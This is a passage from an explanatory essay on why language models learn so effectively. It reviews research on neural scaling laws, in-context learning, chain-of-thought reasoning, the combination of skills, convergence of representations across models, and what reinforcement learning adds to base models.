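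Other kinds of text don't follow the same law. In Python and Rust programs, the gain from each doubling stayed about level up to roughly 1,000 characters. In mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that computers can check, the gain rose until a few hundred characters and then declined. Models have still become very good at programming, so a network can learn text that lacks Hilberg's kind of regularity.

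### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta's theory connects Hilberg's hypothesis to the amount of training data. It assumes that a network can use a relationship between distant tokens only if its training text contains enough evidence that the relationship exists. The argument has five steps:

1. Tokens that are further apart are less closely related. If a story mentions a dog, "bark" is much more likely than usual over the next few words but only slightly more likely 50 words later. For each distance n, the researchers counted how often every pair of tokens occurs n apart and subtracted what chance would produce. The strongest pattern that remains weakens as n^(−β).
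2. A small sample contains accidental patterns. With P training tokens, their typical size is proportional to 1/√P, so a model needs four times as much text to detect a relationship half as strong.
3. A relationship becomes detectable when n^(−β) is larger than the accidental patterns. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. By the weaker form of Hilberg's hypothesis, a perfect predictor that knows n earlier tokens still has an excess uncertainty proportional to n^(−γ).
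5. If a model makes good use of every token within the usable distance and none beyond it, its excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The researchers tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In TinyStories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Doubling the distance weakens the strongest relationship to about 54% of its strength, so the model needs about 3.4 times as much training text to detect it. The longer context then cuts the excess loss by about 20%. Halving the excess loss takes just over three doublings, or about 42 times as much training text.

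| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| How fast relationships weaken with distance (β) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| How fast uncertainty falls with context (γ) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Text needed to halve the excess loss | 42 times as much | 136 times as much |
| Exponent measured in trained models | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The table gives the measured exponents for the eight smallest amounts of text. WikiText needs more data mainly because extra context reduces its uncertainty more slowly.

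### Tests of the prediction

The researchers measured the exponents in the last row by training separate networks on different amounts of text and tuning each one to reach the lowest loss they could. They did not adjust the predicted slopes to fit these results, so the match is fairly impressive.

They also tested the steps behind the prediction. They recorded the loss separately for predictions made from one earlier token, two, three and so on. The curves of loss against the amount of data look quite different, since a model needs more data to benefit from a longer context. But if the theory is right, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β), where n is the number of earlier tokens, should place them all on one curve. This largely worked for both collections. The fit usually got worse when the researchers changed β beyond its margin of error, although the curves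 for a Llama-style network trained on TinyStories fitted better with a β lower than the measured value.

The evidence is still limited. The tests used only two collections of text, and language models wrote one of them. The value of γ for WikiText comes from three points, because the rest of the curve had not settled with the available data. The value of β applies only to distances up to 32 tokens, beyond which the relationships between tokens weaken at a different rate. On TinyStories, including the four largest amounts of text lowered the measured exponent to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range of 0.172 to 0.198. The researchers expect the theory to fail once a model can use all the context it is allowed to see, which may explain the lower exponent.

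A further weakness is that the researchers estimated γ using the same kind of training whose results they wanted to explain. Nobody can count how often every possible passage of 16 tokens occurs, so they used the losses of their best networks as estimates of the conditional entropy. Networks of different designs gave similar values, which does suggest that γ is a property of the text.

In all these experiments the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. Lufkin's results make it more plausible that γ keeps roughly the same value over such distances, but they don't show how β behaves there, and the theory depends on both.

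### Power laws from a random walk

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, looked for scaling laws in data with no power laws. They joined about 8,000 points at random with some 50,000 links to make a network, so a typical point had about a dozen neighbours. A walker started at one point and kept moving to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each point counted as a token, and the list of points the walker visited was the training text.

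This text has none of the statistics in Cagnetta's theory. No point is far more common than the others. Correlations between visits fade exponentially with distance, much faster than under a power law, and only the current point helps predict the next one.

The researchers trained small two-layer transformers to predict the walker's next move. The excess loss still followed power laws, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. Exponential curves fit worse, with average squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

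Sampling error alone can produce a power law for data. If someone estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from D tosses and uses the estimate to predict later tosses, their average excess loss will be about 1/(2D). Twice as many tosses will halve it, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. A table that counts the walker's moves should also have an exponent of 1, so on this task it should eventually improve faster with data than the transformer did. The power law for model size is harder to explain, and Barkeshli and colleagues do not claim to have found its cause.

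The two papers use the symbol α_D for different exponents, so its values of 1.03 and 0.185 measure different things. Barkeshli and colleagues write α_D for the model-size exponent, because they measure it with the amount of data, D, held fixed, and β_N for the data exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues write α_D for the data exponent and β for the rate at which relationships between tokens weaken.

### Simplifying English step by step

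Barkeshli and colleagues then compared ordinary web text with simpler imitations of it. They trained transformers with one or two layers on web text, had them generate new text, and trained other transformers on the output. For an even simpler imitation, they chose each token using only the one before it, with frequencies taken from English. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers.

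| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |

On the simplest imitation of English, the exponent for model size is about twice as high as on real English. To halve the excess loss due to limited size, a developer would need about four times as many parameters for English but only about twice as many for the imitation. The complexity of a text therefore seems to affect how much a larger model helps.

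The exponent for data changes much less. Among the four versions based on English, it ranges from 0.41 to 0.55, and the average for any one version is uncertain by 0.05 to 0.09. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as roughly constant at 0.5. This fits poorly with Cagnetta's theory, which predicts that the data exponent depends on the text.

The random walk itself doesn't refute the theory. In Cagnetta's full formula, the loss falls at the slower of two rates. One is γ/(2β), which depends on how quickly more distant tokens become usable. The other, δ, describes how quickly a network improves its use of tokens already within reach. On a random walk, a model that knows the current point gains nothing from earlier ones, so only δ matters, and a power law can arise without any long-range structure.

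### Conflicting exponents for English

The disagreement over real English is more serious, since researchers have reported very different exponents for training data.

| Estimate | Exponent for data | Text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.095 | about 1,500 times as much |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, predicted for WikiText | 0.141 | 136 times as much |
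| Hoffmann and colleagues, original Chinchilla fit | 0.28 | 12 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 0.37 | 6.5 times as much |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer models | 0.41 to 0.51 | 4 to 5 times as much |

Part of the difference comes from whether researchers allow for a floor, meaning a loss that no amount of data would remove. Suppose the loss falls from 4 to 3 when the text grows tenfold, and the floor is 2. The loss above the floor has halved, from 2 to 1, so the exponent is 0.30. Someone who ignores the floor sees the loss fall by a quarter and calculates an exponent of 0.12. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this mistake can easily make an exponent less than half its true value. The formula Kaplan's team used in 2020 had no floor, and Cagnetta and colleagues mention none in their main fits. If they left it out both when measuring γ and when measuring the models'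 exponents, the two could agree even though both were too low.

The experiments also differed in what limited the models. Cagnetta's networks trained on the same text many times, typically between 8 and 20, so the limit was the amount of text. Barkeshli's networks trained on each text once, so more data also meant more training. Their contexts were only 50 or 100 tokens long, which probably hid the slow gains from longer contexts.

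The exponent also depends on how the network is trained. With a more conventional set-up and the longer of these two contexts, the exponent for model size on ordinary web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect training at every size might remove the power law for model size, because small models often fail to learn things they have room to represent.

### Skills, dimensions and crowded networks

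Other theories explain scaling laws without relying on distance between words. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills or facts, starting with the ones it needs most often. In their theory, the usefulness of these skills follows a power law, as word frequency does under Zipf's law. The tenth most common word, for example, is roughly a tenth as common as the most common one.

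Suppose the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−1.25). If a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to n^(−0.25), so halving it takes 16 times as many skills. The rarest of these will be 16^1.25 = 32 times rarer than the rarest skill the model had before, so it takes 32 times as much text to find as many examples of it. The scaling exponents are therefore 0.25 for model size and 0.2 for data.

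Dębowski obtains the same figures by combining Michaud's formulas with the estimate of 0.8 for Hilberg's exponent. These figures are well above the 0.076 and 0.095 that Kaplan's team measured but below the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. He also proves that, under broad assumptions, Zipf's law implies Hilberg's hypothesis, which in turn implies scaling laws. Cagnetta's theory and the theory of skills may therefore describe related properties of text.

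Newer work develops the idea in simple cases. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how a very simple model's predictions improve with its width when its tokens follow Zipf's law. The calculated curves closely matched results on two collections of real text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues that the loss on each token has one main drop during training, that rarer patterns are learned later, and that the average loss over all tokens looks smooth.

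Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Photographs of a clock taken by a fixed camera have millions of pixels but differ only in the time shown, so their intrinsic dimension is one. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a surface, and about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Data with a lower intrinsic dimension should therefore be easier to learn. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues developed a related theory.

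Wolfram's claim that language is simpler than it seems would have a precise meaning if text had a low intrinsic dimension. But it is unclear how to measure the dimension of a sequence of discrete tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious way to apply the idea to their random walks, which still produced scaling laws.

A theory from Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) attributes scaling laws to how the network stores information. A model represents each token by a list of numbers and has to record more features than the list has entries. In a list of two numbers, only two features can be completely independent. If the model stores a third, reading any of them will pick up some of the others. The errors from this overlap are inversely proportional to the length of the list, largely regardless of how common each feature is.

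*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines this with two other mechanisms and argues that all language models have about the same exponents. As a model becomes confident in its predictions, each training step changes them less, and the excess loss falls in proportion to the inverse cube root of training time. If every step uses new text, the exponent for data is also about 1/3, which is close to both Chinchilla estimates. In Liu and Gore's view, the text mostly affects the constant in front of the power law.

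That constant still strongly affects how much data is needed. With an exponent of 1/3, a text whose constant was half as large would need only an eighth as much data to reach the same excess loss. So even if Liu and Gore are right about the exponent, language could be unusually easy to learn without this being visible in the slope.

Some evidence also contradicts Liu and Gore's claim of a single exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Their random walks gave exponents from 0.68 to 1.36, depending on the network of points. However, Liu and Gore's mechanism applies to text with a few very likely next tokens, and a random walk usually has a dozen equally likely ones.

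### A general shape with a slope that depends on the text

These results can be reconciled if power laws are common to many kinds of learning, while the exponent for a particular text reflects its structure. Training on random walks produced scaling laws without power laws in the data, which supports the first part. Cagnetta's results support the second, because the exponents for stories and encyclopedia articles differed as the theory had predicted. The model-size exponent also changed as Barkeshli's team simplified English, which supports the second part too.

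The evidence for the second part is weaker. It comes from two small collections, and the data exponent hardly changed when Barkeshli's team simplified English. Liu and Gore suggest that each account may be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its probabilities widely, and the statistics of the text determine the slope. Later, the probabilities become more concentrated, and the slope settles near 1/3. On this view, Cagnetta's exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 apply to the early stage.

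Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same network on texts with very different statistics. Computer code would suit this test because Lufkin found that its uncertainty doesn't follow a simple power law. If the structure of the text determines the slope, a network limited only by the amount of code should have an unusual loss curve. If the slope depends on confidence in the next token instead, the curve should eventually look much like the one for English. Training the network repeatedly on the same code would help show whether it was limited by the amount of text or the amount of training.

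### The same text with another learner

Cagnetta's formula contains only statistics of the text, but it applies only to models that become good at using tokens soon after those tokens come within reach. The researchers checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that their transformers improved quickly enough.

They expect shallow networks, word-counting models and kernel methods to do worse on the same text. A kernel method compares a new example with earlier ones using a fixed measure of similarity, so it doesn't learn which features matter. The vocabulary in these experiments has 8,192 tokens, which allows about 550 billion sequences of three tokens and about 10^39 of ten. A learner that treats most of these as unrelated, as the word-count models of 2007 did, needs far too much data to use a longer context.

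Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may share the same exponent on a given text, even if some need several times more data than others. But they leave open whether a different design could do better. On artificial languages with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned from less data than transformers need according to the theory.

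Before large language models existed, a researcher in 2016 could in principle have calculated this exponent. Finding β only requires counting pairs of tokens, and Takahira and colleagues had by then estimated γ at 0.23 by compressing text, most of it news. With β at about 0.9, the formula gives an exponent of roughly 0.13, close to the 0.141 predicted for WikiText. The result is only approximate because their estimate used characters instead of tokens. The researcher would also have had to assume that some network could make good use of a longer context as soon as the data allowed.

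### A scaling law without understanding

None of these theories yet predicts which abilities a model will acquire. Michaud's comes closest, because it implies that more frequently useful skills should appear first. Using it to forecast abilities would require a list of the skills in ordinary text and how often each is useful, which nobody has. A skill such as arithmetic may also depend on several others.

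The Santa Fe process, an artificial source of text that Dębowski uses as an example, shows that a power law reveals little about what a model has learned. The text describes an endless list of coin tosses. Each token gives the result of one toss, such as "toss 12 was heads", and some tosses are reported far more often than others, following Zipf's law. The reports never contradict each other. The text satisfies Hilberg's hypothesis, and a model that memorises the results will improve according to a scaling law. With suitable frequencies, its loss could fall at the same rate as that of a model trained on English, even though it could learn only how the coins landed.

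## Where abilities beyond grammar come from

The abilities that struck researchers most in GPT-3 were learning a task from a few lines of text and answering logic questions, both of which take more than good grammar. Several experiments trace these abilities to patterns in the training data, but most of the patterns are not rules of English, and some occur in data that contain no language.

### Working out what kind of document a prompt is

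In-context learning is puzzling because developers don't train for it, and few web pages look like a list of worked examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that it is a side effect of learning to predict coherent documents. They assume each document has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. A model that infers early on that the document is a biography will predict the rest better.

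Their example of a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". The model treats the prompt as one more document and weighs the concepts that could have produced it:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), added up over all concepts

For illustration, suppose there are only two concepts, equally likely at first, one that puts nationalities after names and one that puts occupations after them. If each example is four times as likely under the nationality concept, one example makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favor and three make them 64 to 1, so the model answers "Polish" for Marie Curie. The examples only help the model choose between patterns it already knew, and teach it nothing about her.

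However, a prompt can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography wouldn't do, and such jumps can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model still gives the best possible answer, provided that each example contains more evidence about the concept than the jumps can obscure. Their proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the data included the right concept.

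They tested the idea on an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens of text. Small transformers learned to use examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. The ability did not appear when all the training documents shared one concept, or when tokens followed one another at random. It also failed when the prompt used a concept missing from the training data. If real models work this way, a task that seems new to a user must resemble something on the web.

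Other researchers have found that transformers are more flexible. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which they imitated an ideal Bayesian predictor even on kinds of mathematical functions that were not in their training data. But some evidence suggests that real language models are not strictly Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner generates more examples by sampling from its own predictions, those predictions should not drift on average, because the examples contain no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research in which language models broke this rule. They may still infer a hidden task, but not by exact Bayesian calculation.

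### Clustered data and rare items

A word like "zebble" is very rare overall, but once it appears in an article, it will probably appear again. Researchers call this clustering burstiness. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether burstiness leads to in-context learning, using pictures of handwritten characters instead of words.

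Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by a numbered label, and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could also look back and copy the label. The researchers tested which method a model had learned by showing it characters it had never seen, with labels chosen at random for that sequence. The model could work out these labels only by looking back.

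Models trained on sequences without clusters relied on what they had memorized in training. Models trained on more bursty sequences got better at using earlier examples in a sequence and worse at recalling what they had learned in training. To use earlier examples well, models also needed to train on many rare characters. Performance on new characters improved as the researchers raised the number of training characters from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.

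A useful language model must both remember common facts and adapt to a new prompt. In this experiment, more of one ability usually meant less of the other until the researchers made some characters much more common than others, in line with Zipf's law. The models kept both abilities when the law's exponent was about 1, which is also roughly its value in natural languages. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may depend on how the model is trained.

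They repeated the experiment with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and none did better than chance. But recurrent networks did better than transformers on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, scoring 95.8% on one version compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. So the right data aren't enough without a suitable learner, and which learner is suitable depends on the data.

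The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on novelty, because models handled new characters in one but failed on new concepts in the other. A likely reason is that models can still label a new character by finding the matching picture and copying its label, but copying isn't enough for a new concept because it changes the rules for what follows what.

### Breaking the parallels in real text

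In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in ordinary English that could serve as examples do in a prompt. A medical report might contain the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". A reader who noticed the first phrase can guess that the second will end in a year. The researchers call such pairs parallel structures.

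To find them, they gave GPT-2 one small training step on earlier phrases and checked whether this improved its prediction of how a later phrase ended. They then replaced the last token of each matching later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random places. They tested all the models on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew" or copying the last word of a list, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

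Breaking the parallels reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 51% on average, while replacing random tokens reduced it by 1.5%. But the two groups of models did equally well after the researchers fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task. The models trained on broken parallels could still learn the tasks, but they were worse at working out from a prompt which task to do. This fits nostalgebraist's suspicion in 2021 that much of what improves with size is the ability to interpret a prompt.

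Exact repetition is only part of the explanation. When the researchers left repeated phrases intact and broke only the looser parallels, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Breaking other long-distance connections reduced accuracy by 17.5%.

The experiment is limited evidence about GPT-3 for two reasons. First, by my reading of the results, the damage shrank with model size, from about 70% in the smallest model to just under 40% in the two largest, and GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger than those. Second, the models had already learned to use examples before the experiment began. Replacing expected tokens with random ones may have trained them to rely less on patterns they had already learned. Chen and colleagues could not afford to train models from scratch, so nobody knows whether a model that never saw parallel phrases would learn to use examples.

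The two halves of a parallel were 343 tokens apart on average. Grammar was easier to learn when related words were close together, but in-context learning seems to depend on similarities across much longer distances. "Regularity" therefore has to include at least two quite different features of text.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that writes out its reasoning gets no new information, so it isn't obvious why its answers improve. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that the reason is how people distribute facts across documents. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has seen many times instead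 of one it has rarely or never seen.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no facts, each true half the time. B matches A 90% of the time, C matches B 90% of the time, and A affects C only through B. If A is true, then:

P(C is true) = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

If A and C never appear together in a model's training data, the model will tend to estimate the probability of C as 0.5, which is how often C is true in general. If it reasons through B, its estimate can get close to 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for chains of any length, where only neighbouring facts appear together in the training data.

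They also trained small transformers on invented worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training text gave the values of only some variables, and the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers then asked the models to estimate one variable in a pair from the other, either immediately or after writing down other variables.

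| What appeared together in a training text | Did writing intermediate steps help? |
|---|---|
| Variables that influence each other, or nearly do | Yes, substantially |
| Clusters copied from the map of a different world | No, because the model had few reliable links to use |
| Nearly all the variables | Hardly at all |

When the training data had the right clusters, a model that wrote out steps became very accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on complete texts that included the tested pairs needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy without writing out steps.

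The most informative comparison is with the clusters from the wrong world, in which the variables had little influence on one another. It shows that step-by-step reasoning needs text in which the things people mention together are also connected in reality.

The invented worlds are much simpler than the real one. The researchers chose worlds with strong connections, because when connections are weak, the overall frequency is a good guess. People also reason with general principles, which these worlds lack. Still, the theory helps explain how chain-of-thought reasoning could go unnoticed for months after GPT-3's release. People who asked for an immediate answer were using the method that works worst when no single document contains the answer.

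### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from scaling laws and ask what a falling loss implies about abilities. Their theory makes four main assumptions:

1. Loss falls with scale according to a formula like Chinchilla's. The theory doesn't explain why.
2. Understanding a passage takes several skills, which nature picks at random from a very large set.
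3. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage. If a council refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", for example, a question might ask who feared it.
4. A model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

If a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, has roughly half the excess loss and makes mistakes on about 5%. If the passages are joined at random into pairs, about 10% of the pairs contain a mistake by the larger model, so it does as well on pairs as the smaller model did on single passages. Each joined passage uses pairs of skills where a single passage used single skills. The same calculation therefore guarantees that the larger model is at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills.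 Another tenfold increase in parameters and text extends this to sets of four.

Because the skills for each passage are chosen at random, we can draw conclusions about skills by counting failed passages. Each skill appears in a great many passages, so a small set of failures can't include most of the passages for a large share of the skills.

With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million possible pairs and 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any training text could demonstrate. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the sets of four must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. If so, the abilities that surprised people could be new mixtures of familiar skills, and no search of the training data would have found them.

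The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which is doubtful because better phrasing alone can lower a model's average loss. The second is doubtful too, because certain skills tend to occur together in real text. Legal knowledge, for example, often appears with the wording of contracts and seldom with organic chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for separate kinds of text, such as science and newspapers, but their theory can't predict where the loss will fall fastest, so it can't predict which abilities will come next.

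*Skill-Mix* (2023) describes the main test of the idea. An examiner picks a random set of skills from a list and asks a chatbot to write a text that uses all of them. Other language models grade the text, and people check some of the grades. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. A list of 100 skills would contain about 75 million sets of five, so GPT-4 had probably not seen most of them. But the test measures writing, whereas the theory concerns comprehension, and GPT-4 had been through post-training, which the theory doesn't cover.

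Models are worse at combining skills when the skills are taught in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks and asked them to perform a combination. The examples sometimes made performance worse, because the models had trouble recognising which skill belonged where, even when the prompt included worked steps. Matching each example to its step in the combined task helped. The results show that a model given the skills for a task can still fail to combine them, though this doesn't contradict Arora and Goyal, whose theory is about skills learned in training.

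### Language, the world and the learner

Models of other kinds of data also improve smoothly with scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) reports that the loss follows a power law with a floor for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems, as it does for text. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports power laws for a newer kind of image generator, which starts with a coarse picture and adds detail. Models trained on random walks follow power laws too, so the general shape of the curve is no evidence that language is special.

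However, what a model learns by lowering its loss depends on its data. An image model improves by predicting shapes and textures, and it can't learn to write software from photographs of landscapes. The web contains software, legal advice and worked arithmetic problems because people write about nearly everything they do. People also write both tasks and answers as text, so a text predictor can take instructions without any extra components.

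The example about France involves three kinds of structure. English speakers say "the capital of France" and not "the of France capital", which is a regularity of language. Paris has an oceanic climate whatever language people describe it in, which is a regularity of the world. An encyclopedia covers countries and cities on separate pages, which reflects how people organise what they know. A model that does better after writing "Paris" depends on all three, and also on how it learns and computes.

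Most of the experiments on in-context learning and reasoning concern the world, how people tend to write about it, or the learner. Chan and colleagues used no words in their experiments, and the worlds Prystawski and colleagues used had little or no grammar. Parallel phrases are the closest to a property of language, but they often occur because a writer is reporting several similar facts.

### Whether models of pictures and text agree

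*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence that models learn about the world through text. Huh and colleagues compared how image models and language models arrange the same things internally. They gave photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model, listed each item's nearest neighbours in both, and counted how many the lists shared. The arrangements become more alike as the models get larger. Huh and colleagues suggest that all such models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

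If a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text both represent dogs as similar to wolves, the most likely common cause is that dogs resemble wolves. Much of the structure that a language model learns from text would then reflect structure in the world. But the models may also agree partly because people chose which features of a picture to mention in its caption, and because researchers build and train the models in similar ways.

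Critics have since questioned how much the models agree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance effects. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), agreement about nearest neighbours still grew with model size after this correction, but the growth in a measure that compares the whole arrangement largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore limit the claim of agreement to local neighbourhoods.

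Larger models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs to compare, and two 50-layer networks have 2,500, so the best score tends to be higher even if the networks have nothing in common. But Shi and colleagues show that correcting a best score of this kind can itself remove the growth in the broader measure. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether the whole arrangements converge.

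*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about where models agree. Its experiments found growing agreement about which things are connected, even across the whole arrangement, but much less agreement about the exact distances between them. Similarly, an underground railway map shows the right connections between stations but distorts how far apart they are. The experiments found the same pattern in models of video and text.

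*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging towards. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that correlations alone can't show what an internal pattern represents. If dogs and grass often appear together in photographs, two models could agree because both have learned that accidental link. The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which text and pictures lead models to similar judgements about which things are alike, but it doesn't show that a language model has recovered the world's full structure.

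### What reinforcement learning adds

Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this training creates new abilities, then the training text can't fully explain what current models do. To find out whether it does, researchers usually examine the base model, the version that has only been through pretraining.

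*NeuReasoner* (2026) describes the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, by making correct solutions that it rarely produces more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example using a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers picked 29 school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and that it got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. But a single random attempt already succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were well within the base model's reach and couldn't show whether training can extend that reach.

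*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger result, that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring the model's performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. For the Qwen3 models, one such opening is "Alright", according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). The researchers could even make an arbitrary token trigger reasoning by substituting it for an existing cue in the training data. This looks much like the mechanism Xie and colleagues proposed, with the opening word as evidence about what kind of document follows. Two tokens can't contain instructions for solving a mathematics problem, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed.

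Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can add something. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of activity inside models during training and found 13 that had no detectable link to reasoning early on but a clear one by the end. The paper concludes that training built these from scratch, although a pattern that is new as a whole may still combine older parts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise through this kind of combination, as a model practises small steps it can sometimes do and then links them into solutions that the base model lacked.

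The two sides may be describing the same facts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and training raises the success rate on each step from 50% to 95%. The model then solves the problem on 60% of attempts instead of about one in 1,000. A researcher who gave the base model 64 attempts would have a 6% chance of seeing a success and would probably report a new ability. With 5,000 attempts, the same researcher would almost certainly find that the base model already had the ability. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so any solution is "already present" if attempts are unlimited, and the claim is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

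*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard the task is for the base model. If the model already succeeds sometimes, training mostly makes it more reliable, but near the limit of its competence, training may help it find new solutions. A model that never reaches a correct answer, however, gets no reward to learn from. The review adds that training on a stronger model's output does extend the range of problems a model can solve, apparently because that text contains something new to it.

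If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, then models learned more reasoning from pretraining text than their ordinary answers showed, and that text explains much of what they can do today. If it creates abilities, part of the explanation is practice and the rules of mathematics, which a computer can use to check answers in any language. GPT-3 had no such training in 2020, so neither possibility changes what needs explaining about the original surprise.

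Even the first answer would only weakly support the idea that language itself is unusually regular. Pretraining data include many worked solutions, and OpenAI deliberately added some to GPT-4's. A model that learns to reason from them is learning from a record of how people solved problems, which happens to be in words.
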